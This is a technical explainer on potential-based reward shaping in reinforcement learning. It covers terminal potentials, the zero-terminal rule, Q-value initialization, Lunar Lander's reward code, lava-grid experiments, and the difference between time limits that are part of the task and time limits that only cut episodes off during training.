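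If the agents may choose at random, the problem appears at a slightly smaller M. In the original game, the safe branch is part of an equilibrium only if agent 2 is unpredictable on the risky branch. If agent 2 always chose a there, for example, agent 1 could take the risky branch, choose a as well and get 10. Suppose both agents toss a coin there. Without shaping, the risky branch is worth (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average, so agent 1 should avoid it. With shaping, it is worth (10 + M − 10)/2 = M/2, which exceeds the safe branch's 9 when M is above 18. Taking the risky branch and tossing coins is then an equilibrium, with a mismatch half the time. The safe branch is no longer part of any equilibrium, because agent 1 can secure M/2 by tossing a coin, whatever agent 2 does.

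### Why earlier work on games did not find this

Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged. Their proof fixes the policies of all agents but one and sums the remaining agent's shaped rewards over an infinite sequence of steps, so no end-state term appears. The proof is correct for discounted games that never end but does not cover games that stop.

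Devlin and Kudenko also ran the coordination game with γ = 1, using pairs of Q-learners. They repeated each of three set-ups 100 times: no shaping, a helpful potential that guided the agents towards a match, and a misleading potential that gave the mismatch state a value of 15. The agents settled on a match 72% of the time without shaping and every time with the helpful potential. With the misleading potential, they took the safe branch and never settled on a match or a mismatch. Devlin and Kudenko concluded that shaping had changed which equilibrium the agents reached but had not created a new one.

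A potential of 15 could not have created one, because it would raise the payoff for a mismatch only from −10 to 5, which is still below 9. The length of the episodes may also have protected the agents. Devlin and Kudenko report 300,000 action choices in 100,000 episodes, or three per episode, although two are enough to reach any of the payoffs. The agents apparently acted once more after the mismatch, and the shaping reward for leaving that state would have cancelled the 15.

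For comparison, Devlin and Kudenko gave another set of agents plain bonuses, not based on potentials, including 30 for entering the mismatch state. These agents did learn to mismatch, but the comparison changes the size of the bonus as well as its form. A plain bonus of 15 would not have made the mismatch an equilibrium, because each agent could still have gained by switching to a match. A potential of 30 would have had the same effect as the plain bonus if the episode had ended on arrival, since no later step would have subtracted it. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it could not have revealed the problem with endings.

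Lu and colleagues avoid the problem with their zero-terminal rule, which forces M to be 0 if the game ends at the mismatch. Their result is also more general, because they allow each agent its own potential and prove a converse: if the shaping rewards are not potential-based, there may be a game whose equilibria change.

Separate potentials can cause a different kind of damage if they are not set to zero in terminal states. Suppose only agent 1 has a potential above 20 in the mismatch state. Neither a match nor a mismatch is then stable, because agent 1 would switch from a match and agent 2, who still loses 10 in a mismatch, would switch from that. In the only remaining equilibrium, agent 1 takes the risky branch and both agents toss a coin. They end in a mismatch half the time, so their average payoff in the original game falls to 0, compared with 9 on the safe branch.

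## Setting the terminal potential to zero

The usual fix for the end-state term is the zero-terminal rule, which sets the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. Shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(s_0), to every finished episode from a given start, so it cannot change which policy is best. However, if the other potentials are negative, the agent gets a bonus on the last step even when it steps into lava, which may make agents die more often early in training.

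### What changes on the last step

Setting Φ(s_N) to zero removes the end-state term from the shaped return:

shaped return = U + γ^N · 0 − Φ(s_0) = U − Φ(s_0).

Setting the terminal potential to zero changes only the last shaping reward, from γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1}) to −Φ(s_{N−1}). In the two-goal example, where the starting state has a potential of 0, both shaping rewards become zero. The agent then compares the task rewards of 0 and 100 and chooses correctly.

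The last shaping reward can look odd. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds 1 to the potentials, so that cells 1 to 4 have potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and G has 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks from cell 2 to G receives the following shaping rewards.

| Step | Discount | Shaping reward with Φ(G) = 1 | Shaping reward with Φ(G) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
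| 4 to G | 0.81 | 0.15 | −0.75 |
| Discounted total | | 0.479 | −0.25 |

Under the rule, the agent loses 0.75 when it reaches the goal. But it has already gained shaping rewards by approaching the goal, and Grześ explains that the last step neutralises them. If the potential falls along the way instead, the earlier shaping rewards are negative and the last one offsets them.

The total is −Φ(s_0) in every finished episode, not only on average. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this fact to extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of the grid. The 1999 theorem does not cover such agents because it assumes a policy can depend on the full state.

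Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The same state can therefore have zero potential in an episode that stops there and keep its usual potential in an episode that passes through it.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes zero terminal potentials as the only requirement on Φ when episodes are finite. Bahrpeyma notes that the rule is sufficient but not necessary. However, a designer can apply it without knowing anything about the task's rewards or transitions.

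### Terminal states and initial Q-values

A second argument for the rule comes from Q-value initialization. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the potential to a Q-learner's initial Q-values has the same effect as giving it shaping rewards.

Take two Q-learners with the same learning rate α. The first receives shaping rewards. The second doesn't, but its initial Q-value for every action in state s is higher than the first learner's by Φ(s). Suppose that both go through the same sequence of steps. Each update changes a Q-value by α times an error, which is the target minus the old estimate. As long as the second learner's Q-values are still higher by exactly Φ, the errors for a step from s to s′ are

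- r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) for the first learner, and
- r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] for the second.

These are the same terms in a different order. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the gap of Φ(s) persists through every later update. The gap is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that picks actions by comparing their Q-values.

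The argument needs one more condition when s′ is terminal. The agent takes no action there, so the second learner has no Q-value to raise by Φ(s′), and both learners use zero for the value of s′. The errors become

- r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − Q(s, a) for the first learner, and
- r − Φ(s) − Q(s, a) for the second.

They differ by γΦ(s′), so for γ above 0 they agree only if the terminal state has a potential of zero. Wiewiora does not discuss terminal states, but Müller and Kudenko use the equivalence to justify setting the terminal potential to zero.

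With the corridor's original potentials, cell 4 has a potential of −0.25. The first learner starts with a Q-value of 0 for going right from there, and the second starts with −0.25. Both step into G and receive the task reward of 1. If Φ(G) is 0, the first learner's target is 1.25 and the second's is 1, so both have an error of 1.25. If Φ(G) is 1, the first learner's target rises to 2.15, and its error no longer matches the second's. It will learn a value that is 0.9 too high, however often it reaches the goal.

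A fixed table entry of Φ(s′) for the terminal state would restore the match, but both learners would then make the same permanent mistake.

Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to similar methods. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result holds exactly for neural networks, where updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

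The equivalence also means that the level of the potentials can affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora warns that if the initial Q-values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. A distance-based potential that is negative everywhere except at the goal acts like low initial Q-values.

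### Dropping the last shaping reward instead

It is easy to confuse the rule with the remedy that Grześ proposed in 2010 and later rejected, which leaves out the shaping reward on the last step. The shaping rewards then stop one step early and add up to

γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s_0).

The agent keeps the potential of the second-to-last state, which it can usually influence as much as the last one.

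Designers often create this situation without intending to, by writing a fixed reward for the outcome over whatever the last step would otherwise have earned. An example is Lunar Lander, a standard practice task in which an agent steers a small spacecraft onto a landing pad. Its source code, Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, computes a quantity that works as a potential:

Φ = −100 · distance to the pad − 100 · speed − 100 · tilt + 10 for each leg on the ground.

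On an ordinary step, the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) minus a small cost for fuel. If the body of the craft hits the ground or the craft leaves the view to the side, the code replaces the entire reward for that step with −100. If the craft comes to rest, the code replaces it with +100. Without discounting, the return is therefore

Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s_0) ± 100 − fuel used before the last step.

The craft starts about 1.41 units above the pad, where one unit is half the height of the view. Φ(s_0) is therefore about −141, or lower if the random initial push makes the craft move faster. The table compares four possible endings, leaving out that push and the fuel. "With the rule" means that the last step has the outcome reward of ±100 plus a shaping reward of −Φ(s_{N−1}).

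| Ending | Φ one step earlier | Return as coded | Return with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level landing on the pad | 20 | 261 | 241 |
| Level landing half a unit from the pad | −30 | 211 | 241 |
| Slow crash near the pad | −70 | −29 | 41 |
| Fast crash far from the pad | −230 | −189 | 41 |

In a crash, the leftover potential is an extra penalty for being fast, tilted or far from the pad just before impact. In a landing, the speed is close to zero and both legs are normally down, so the leftover potential depends mostly on the distance from the pad.

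The second row shows that this term is useful. The code gives +100 for coming to rest anywhere, so with the zero-terminal rule a landing beside the pad would be worth as much as one on it, apart from fuel. The agent has a lasting reason to aim for the pad only because the code leaves a potential uncancelled. To follow the rule, Lunar Lander's designer would have had to put the preference for the pad into the task reward.

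Discounting also matters because the code computes Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without γ. An agent that discounts its rewards then counts each state's potential slightly more when it enters the state than when it leaves. The difference is (1 − γ) times the potential, discounted for the time of arrival. At γ = 0.99, hovering in a state with a potential of −50 incurs a penalty of 0.5 per step.

None of this is a bug, since neither the code nor the documentation mentions policy invariance, and the potential is part of how the task defines success. But Gymnasium's documentation page, *Lunar Lander*, describes the 100 points as an "additional" reward, so a reader could conclude that the last step also includes its usual shaping reward. The code discards that shaping reward, along with the last step's fuel cost. The code is from version 2 of the task, and the documentation lists no change to the rewards in version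 3.

*Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) uses the same pattern in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The potential is minus the patient's total damage. The reward for an ordinary step is 100 times the change in potential, minus a penalty for the drugs given. The last step omits both terms and gives a reward of −250 for death or +250 for a return to health.

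The leftover term is thus −100 times the damage one step before the end. It probably does little harm here. The level of damage also determines when a patient counts as dead or healthy, so without discounting the leftover should be similar for all deaths and similar for all recoveries. It is more negative for deaths, so it adds to the existing reward advantage of recovery over death.

### A bonus for ending badly

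Under the zero-terminal rule, the last shaping reward is −Φ(s_{N−1}), which is positive whenever Φ(s_{N−1}) is negative. From a given state, the agent therefore receives the same shaping reward for stepping into the goal as for stepping into lava.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2022) noticed this in *Reward Machines*, which describes tasks as small diagrams of stages. In one example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0, and delivering the coffee ends it with a reward of 1.

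They compute the optimal value of each stage from the diagram alone and use minus that value as the potential. With γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has the coffee and −1 afterwards. The middle column below gives the shaping rewards for this potential, and the last column gives them for the same potential without the minus sign.

| What happens on the step | Shaping reward with −V\* | Shaping reward with V\* |
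|---|---|---|
| No change of stage before the coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Robot picks up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| No change of stage with the coffee | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Robot breaks a decoration before the coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Robot breaks a decoration with the coffee | 1 | −1 |
| Robot delivers the coffee | 1 | −1 |

With −V\*, a robot without coffee gets its largest shaping reward, 0.9, for breaking a decoration, but this doesn't make breakage optimal. A robot that wandered forever without coffee would collect 0.09 on every step, and the discounted sum of those rewards is also 0.9.

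Toro Icarte and colleagues regret that they cannot give good and bad endings different potentials, since the guarantee requires the same potential for all of them. With discounting, that potential must normally be zero. The bonus for bad endings comes from the sign chosen for the potential, not from this rule. With V\* as the potential, breaking a decoration has a large negative shaping reward, and delivery still has a total reward of 0.

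Whether the bonus attracts an agent also depends on the agent's initial Q-values. Toro Icarte and colleagues set them all to 2 in their grid experiments. When a robot breaks a decoration and receives 0.9 or 1, its estimate for that action falls below those of the untried actions. If the estimates started at zero, the same reward would raise the estimate instead. Shaping did speed up ordinary Q-learning in those grids.

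### Deaths in the lava grid

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents started in roughly that position. The two researchers trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The expectation comes from a second set of estimates, called the critic. The task was LavaCrossing from the MiniGrid collection, with γ = 0.99 and a new map in every episode. The agents had no memory and saw only an area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

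The experiment compared unshaped training with training under each of two potentials. One was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Both were scaled to −1 at the start and set to zero in the goal and the lava.

The straight-line distance from start to goal is about 8.5 cells. Halfway along, the potential is −0.5, so a step into lava has a shaping reward of +0.5. The best possible step towards the goal has

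0.99 · (−3.24/8.49) + 0.5 ≈ 0.12.

An agent that keeps going can still earn the rest of the 0.5, and somewhat more because of discounting, but it gets the shaping rewards in small pieces and only if it survives. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. Only the task reward separates the two outcomes, and it is 0 for lava and positive for the goal, so death is never optimal. (At the time limit, the last state keeps its potential, which changes the total by about 0.04 at most.)

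Wiewiora's equivalence helps explain why the bonus can still mislead an agent early in training. A shaped Q-learner with initial values of zero behaves like an unshaped one with an initial value of −0.5 for every action in that cell. Stepping into lava has a true value of 0, which improves on that estimate by 0.5, whereas a good step towards the goal improves on it by only 0.12. The initial values are so low that ending the episode immediately with no reward looks attractive.

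For PPO the match is only approximate, but similar reasoning applies. If the critic's estimates equalled V − Φ, the shaping rewards would cancel and each action's advantage estimate would be the same as without shaping. An untrained critic's estimates are far from V − Φ, so the shaping rewards can influence the agent until the critic learns better estimates.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore predicted more deaths early in training. They ran 10 agents with different random seeds in each condition and counted how many episodes in the first 500,000 of 3 million steps ended in lava. The table also gives the agents' average success rate in tests throughout training.

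| Potential | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view | Average success, 7×7 view | Average success, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% | 56% | 44% |
| Shortest path | 28.9% | 43.0% | 84% | 79% |
| Straight line | 53.3% | 58.2% | 45% | 45% |

Deaths rose under both potentials with either view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar pre-registered their comparisons of average success before the runs. In these comparisons, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and no shaping with each view, although its advantage over no shaping was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from no shaping.

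The comparison of death rates was exploratory, but the increase from 18.7% to 58.2% is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 30 to 48 percentage points).

The zero-terminal rule's share of the increase is less clear. The bonus for lava is similar for the two potentials, since both run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Yet with the larger view, the shortest-path potential raised the death rate by only 6 percentage points, while the straight-line potential raised it by 31. Most of the 31-point increase probably occurred because the straight-line potential ignores the lava and draws the agent towards it even where there is no gap, whereas the shortest-path potential leads to the gap. The experiment does not isolate the rule's effect, because it has no condition that keeps the potential fixed and changes only how the last step is rewarded.

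Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to warn agents about the lava by lowering the straight-line potential by about 0.118 in every cell next to it. This made entering such a cell less attractive, but it made leaving more attractive by the same amount, even when the agent left by stepping into the lava. The early death rate with the larger view was 56.3%, slightly higher than without the warning, and average success barely changed. Because Φ must be zero in the lava itself, no potential can add a lasting penalty for dying, so a designer who wants one has to put it in the task reward.

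The deaths happened mostly early in training. In unshaped training with the larger view, 61% of episodes ended in lava during the first 50,000 steps, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. The shortest-path agents had more early deaths but still learned faster. Early deaths do little harm in a simulation, but they would matter much more for a robot that trains in the real world.

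### Raising the potential

The obvious remedy is to add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state, large enough to make those potentials positive, while keeping terminal potentials at zero. This lowers the reward by (1 − γ)c on each ordinary step and by c on the last step, which leaves the ranking of finished episodes unchanged, as in the centring method of De Asis and colleagues.

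Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried c = 1 with the shortest-path potential. The shortest path from the start has 12 moves, which gives the following shaping rewards before and after the shift.

| Step | Original potential | Potential raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One cell closer, from 6 moves away | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| No movement, 6 moves away | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Into lava, from 6 moves away | 0.5 | −0.5 |
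| Into the goal, from 1 move away | 0.083 | −0.917 |

Entering lava now brings a penalty of 0.5, and standing still brings a small penalty instead of a small reward. The last row shows the drawback: the shift also lowers the reward for reaching the goal, because the goal is a terminal state too. In this grid, the task reward for reaching the goal after n steps is 1 − 0.9n/324, or 0.94 for an efficient episode of 20 steps. The shift reduces the total reward on the last step of such an episode from 1.03 to 0.03. If the agent needs more than 30 steps, the last step's total is negative, so an inexperienced agent that stumbles on the goal after a long search is penalised on the step that should encourage it.

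Müller and Kudenko derive how much room there is for a shift. Suppose that Q-values start at zero and the only task reward is 1 at the goal. The first step into the goal looks good if 1 − Φ(s) is above 0, and the first step into another terminal state looks bad if −Φ(s) is below 0. Together, these conditions require

0 < Φ(s) < 1

in every state from which an episode can end. The original lava potentials violate the lower limit. The raised ones meet it except at the start, but close to the goal they come within 0.083 of the upper limit, and the time penalty in the task reward soon uses up that margin. A designer could halve the potentials and raise them by 0.5 instead of 1. That would roughly halve the price at the goal, but it would also halve the guidance on every other step.

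Müller and Kudenko originally proposed shifts to offset a constant reward on every step, so that the first attempt at an action looks good only if it raises the potential. Their shift is the constant b/(γ − 1), which again adds b to the reward on every ordinary step. It raises the potential when b is negative and lowers it when b is positive. They warn that the shift can make all terminal states look attractive or all of them look unattractive.

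Their experiments with neural networks suggest that the better direction depends on what the terminal states are. They used γ = 0.99 and 10 runs per setting.

- In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 1 per step until it fails. The potential helped when b was zero or negative. When b was positive, performance stayed close to zero. A b of 0.1, for example, lowers the potential by 10 and adds a bonus of 10 to the step on which the pole falls.
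- In Mountain Car, each step has a reward of −1 and the only terminal state is the goal. A b of 1 worked best. It lowers the potential by 100, which adds 100 to the step into the goal.

These results don't isolate the effect of the last step either, because b also changes the reward on every other step. Müller and Kudenko attribute the pattern mainly to those other changes, but both effects have the same direction in each task. Lava grids are harder because they have both good and bad terminal states, and a constant shift changes the last reward by the same amount for both.

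Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the raised potential on SimpleCrossing, a grid of the same size with a wall in place of the lava, and not on lava itself. They were investigating a different problem. With the smaller view and the original shortest-path potential, 3 of 10 agents never learned the task and walked in loops until time ran out. The small bonus for standing still, which adds up over 324 steps, seemed a likely cause. The failed agents collected more total undiscounted reward in an episode that timed out than in one that reached the goal.

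Raising the potential turned that bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned, whereas all agents learned without shaping. Loops were about as common as before. After 500,000 steps, 5 of the 10 agents had a training success rate below 5%, compared with 3 under the original potential, which is consistent with the weaker signal at the goal. Average success was similar to that under the original potential and clearly lower than without shaping.

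Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose this test after seeing the loops, so they treat it as exploratory. Ten runs are also too few to distinguish 2 failures from 3. Still, the runs suggest that the bonus for standing still was not the only cause of the loops. The runs don't show whether raising the potential would reduce deaths, because SimpleCrossing has no fatal states.

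## Two meanings of a time limit

The looping agents in SimpleCrossing walked until the time limit stopped them. A learner should treat that last step differently depending on whether the task is time-limited, so that only the rewards before the limit count, or time-unlimited, so that the limit only resets the agent during training. The right potential for the last state also depends on this distinction, but confusing the two cases harms learning even without shaping.

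### One step with two possible targets

Suppose an agent in the corridor, again with γ = 0.9, steps from cell 3 to cell 4 just as its time runs out. The step earns no reward, and G is one more step away. In a time-limited task the agent can no longer reach G, so the target for this step is 0. In a time-unlimited task it could have collected a reward of 1 on the next step, so the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

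Pardo et al. (2018) give a rule for each kind of task. If the agent has k steps left before it moves from s to s′ with reward r, the targets are as follows.

| Task | Target at a terminal state | Target at the time limit | Target on any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited | r | r | r + γV(s′, k − 1) |
| Time-unlimited | r | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |

In the time-limited task, the value depends on the remaining time as well as on the cell. Going right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 with two steps left and 0 with one step left, so these are two different states, and the agent needs to tell them apart. Pardo and colleagues call this "time-awareness". The simplest way to provide it is to add the remaining time to the agent's input. In the time-unlimited task, the agent doesn't need to know the remaining time, but the learner has to keep bootstrapping when the limit cuts an episode off, which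 they call "partial-episode bootstrapping".

The common mistake is to use a value of zero at the time limit without telling the agent the time. If time runs out on half of the agent's moves from cell 3 to cell 4, the learner averages targets of 0 and 0.9 and settles on about 0.45. This is off by about 0.45 in both cases, and any other single number would be further from one of the two correct values.

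The average also depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, the episode ends there on one visit in T. If it always leaves at once, the episode never ends there. The targets therefore change with the policy, although the task stays the same.

Optimal control methods for a fixed horizon have long used the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues credit Harada with bringing the idea to reinforcement learning in 1997, but they complain that the field's popular algorithms and benchmarks had overlooked it.

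### Jumping at the last moment

Some time-limited tasks are impossible to solve without a clock. In one example from the paper, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. With a limit of five steps and no discounting, jumping on the first step gives a return of 1 − 4 = −3, jumping on the fourth gives 0 and jumping on the fifth gives 1.

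A time-aware agent can work this out backwards. With one step left, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0. With two steps left, jumping is worth 1 − 1 = 0, while staying is worth 1 because the agent can still jump on the next step. The same comparison favours staying at every earlier step.

An agent that can't observe the time has to jump with the same probability every time it is in A. With a limit of five steps, any chance of jumping makes its expected return negative, so its best policy is to stay put for a return of 0. Pardo and colleagues make the same claim for every limit above one step, but with a limit of two and no discounting, an agent that jumps with probability 0.5 averages a return of 0.25. A learner that averages complete returns instead of bootstrapping has the same problem, since the time is still missing from the agent's input.

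In another example, an agent is stuck in a queue of cars nine slots from an exit. The only reward is 1, for reaching the exit. Staying in the queue moves the agent forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but ends the episode in a collision with probability 0.1. With unlimited time, staying is better, because an agent that keeps overtaking gets past each slot with probability only about 0.89 (0.8/0.9). With one slot and one step left, overtaking is better, because it reaches the exit with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5. PPO with the remaining time as an input learned to switch between staying and overtaking, whereas standard PPO learned a fixed mixture of the two that varied with the random seed.

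### Two goals and three steps

A small grid world shows how the wrong target can produce a policy that is bad for both kinds of task. Two goals in opposite corners give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. Each episode starts in a random cell and lasts at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three tabular Q-learners on such episodes with γ = 0.99, choosing actions at random so that all three gathered the same kind of experience.

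For the learner without a clock, they take the limit to arrive on one visit in three. On the other two visits it bootstraps from the next cell, so its estimate for a cell that is not next to a goal is

V(s) = −1 + ⅔ · 0.99 · V(best neighbouring cell).

The table compares the correct values for each task with the values this formula gives for cells at different distances from the larger goal, ignoring the smaller one.

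| Moves to the larger goal | Correct value with three steps left | Estimate without a clock | Correct value with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

In the last row, three steps are too few to reach the goal, so the agent should stay put in the time-limited task. But the learner bootstraps on two visits in three, which spreads the goal's value outwards, and the resulting estimate of 12 makes the trip look worthwhile. The agent sets off and is penalised for three wasted moves.

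In the time-unlimited task, the learner without a clock instead makes estimates that are too low. From a cell next to the smaller goal and seven moves from the larger one, walking to the larger goal is worth about 40 and stepping into the smaller one is worth 19. But the learner estimates the value of the longer walk at about 1.4, so it chooses the smaller goal, with its reward of 20.

Pardo and colleagues report that this learner always headed for the closest goal, whether or not it had time to get there. The time-aware learner headed for the closest goal when it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed put. The third learner, which bootstrapped at the limit, always headed for the goal worth 50, although none of its training episodes lasted more than three steps.

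### Simulated robots

To test time-awareness on harder problems, Pardo and colleagues trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an extra input on 19 standard control tasks, most of them involving simulated robots. They used 10 random seeds per task and a time limit of 1,000 steps (50 in one arm-reaching task). In both versions, they treated the limit as a true ending.

With γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed about equally at first, but then standard PPO stopped improving, for example in the walking tasks Walker2d and Humanoid. This is probably because a poor walker usually falls long before the time limit. As it improves, more of its episodes end at the limit, so the conflicting targets become more common.

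With γ = 1, standard PPO often got drastically worse during training. A pendulum task, in which the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, suggests why. With γ = 0.99, the correct value for an agent that never fails is about 100 with 1,000 steps left and 9.6 with 10 steps left. Without discounting, the values are 1,000 and 10, so the gap between them is about ten times as large. The time-aware agent learned how the value falls as time runs out, but the standard agent, which can't see the time left, learned a constant.

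Observing the remaining time also changed how the agents behaved. Hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, so this behaviour is right for a 300-step task but useless for a robot that should keep going.

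For the second case, they trained PPO to bootstrap at the limit. This Hopper agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, from episodes of 200 steps (300 in the paper's description of the experiment). It did significantly better than standard PPO, as did a two-legged walker trained the same way. In a third task, an agent had to push a cube to a target, after which a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, enough for about one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than the one that didn't.

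These comparisons show the direction of the effect, but Pardo and colleagues present them as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the size of the error. They also explain why agents without a clock often do well anyway. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, as in Atari games with a five-minute cap. The observations may contain hints about the time, such as the distance covered. A low discount factor also helps, because it makes the remaining rewards matter less.

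Bootstrapping at the limit also has a weakness, because it relies on the estimate for the last state. If every episode starts in the same place and stops early, the agent may never see what lies beyond the cut-off, so that estimate will be little more than a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

### Old experience goes stale

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that a large buffer can badly slow learning. One of their examples was a grid world with a reward of −1 per step and a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues repeated it with tabular Q-learning and 30 seeds, and also found that performance fell quickly as the buffer grew. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

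Their explanation is that the places where time runs out change as the agent improves, so stored cut-offs no longer match its behaviour. The reward in this task makes the problem worse, because a cut-off that counts as an ending has a target of −1, the same as a step into the goal. Early in training the agent runs out of time all over the grid, and a large buffer keeps these false goals long after the agent stops visiting them.

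### Separate signals for the two endings

A learner can apply the right rule only if the environment returns the reason an episode ended. In Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, each step returned a single "done" flag. The reason was available only in a separate dictionary of extra information, which many programmers didn't know about. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network) and found that only one handled time limits correctly.

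In version 0.26, Gym's developers therefore split the flag into the "terminated" and "truncated" signals that Gymnasium still uses. They rejected alternatives that would have let old programs run unchanged, because the old mistake would then have gone unnoticed. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* shows the correction, which is to multiply the next state's value in the target by (1 − terminated) instead of (1 − done).

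Designers still have to make the new signals match the kind of task they have in mind. By Gymnasium's convention, a limit that is part of the task counts as termination, and the agent's observation must then include the remaining time. The library has a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, that adds the current time step to the observation. But the standard way to set a limit is another wrapper, which always reports truncation. A designer who uses it for a task in which only the first 1,000 steps matter will get an agent trained for the endless version.

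*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent drives as though the race went on, which is safer but slower over the race itself.

### What current training code does

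*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as "standard off-policy practice" (off-policy algorithms learn from stored experience). This is still easy to implement incorrectly, mainly because fast simulators reset themselves. When an episode times out, the simulator immediately starts a new one and returns its first state. A learner that bootstraps from that state uses the value of a starting state instead of the value of the state the agent had reached.

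Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, met this problem when they adapted SAC, an algorithm that uses a replay buffer, to train walking robots in thousands of parallel simulations. They changed the simulator's interface so that it also returns the state just before the reset. With d = 1 for any ending and b = 1 for a timeout, their target is

r + γ · (b + 1 − d) · V(s̃),

where s̃ is the state before the reset if the episode timed out and the ordinary next state otherwise. The factor in brackets is 0 after a fall and 1 in all other cases.

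They store the state s̃ in the buffer rather than its estimated value, because SAC may reuse a step much later, after the value estimates and the policy have changed. PPO can compute the value once, since it uses each step soon after collecting it and then discards it.

Training code also has to deal with a third kind of boundary. PPO collects experience in blocks of fixed length, and a block often ends in the middle of an episode. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of fast routines for computing returns and advantages, treats the three cases separately:

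- After a termination, the next state has a value of zero.
- After a truncation, the calling program must supply the value of the cut-off state, because the next entry in the block belongs to another episode.
- At the end of a block, the program supplies the value of the next state and the episode continues in the following block.

Not every library makes these distinctions. Zehnder notes that PufferLib 3.0, which is built for speed, has a single "dones" flag and no way to supply a value at a cut-off. In Zehnder's benchmarks on an H100 processor, handling truncation made one common advantage calculation roughly 40% slower with 4,096 parallel environments. But that calculation took only about 2% of the time in a full PPO update with a large network, even when written as a slow loop, so leaving truncation out saves little time.

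*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) also uses remaining time, in an agent with two levels of control. A high-level policy picks a new subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy pursues it. The value of a subgoal depends on how many steps are left before the next one replaces it, so Liu and Jing learn a separate value for each number of remaining steps. Their full method succeeded in 32.8% of trials on a hard task with a four-legged robot, compared with 9.6% for an earlier method. But all the variants in their ablations used the remaining time, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from it.

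### How much the error costs

Like Pardo and colleagues' 2018 conference paper, *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from bootstrapping at the limit. The improvements were largest for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often than the others, as we would expect if they come from how the cut-offs are handled.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same correction for walking robots trained with PPO. The robots' observations did not include the time, so the critic could predict a fall but not a timeout. The paper also reviews several existing programs and reports that programmers often avoided the problem by assuming that episodes never time out, or time out only on the last step of a block of experience.

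Sabatini and colleagues report that their version of SAC matched PPO on seven robots. They changed the handling of timeouts, the initial exploration, the action limits and the length of the returns, but did not test the timeout correction separately.

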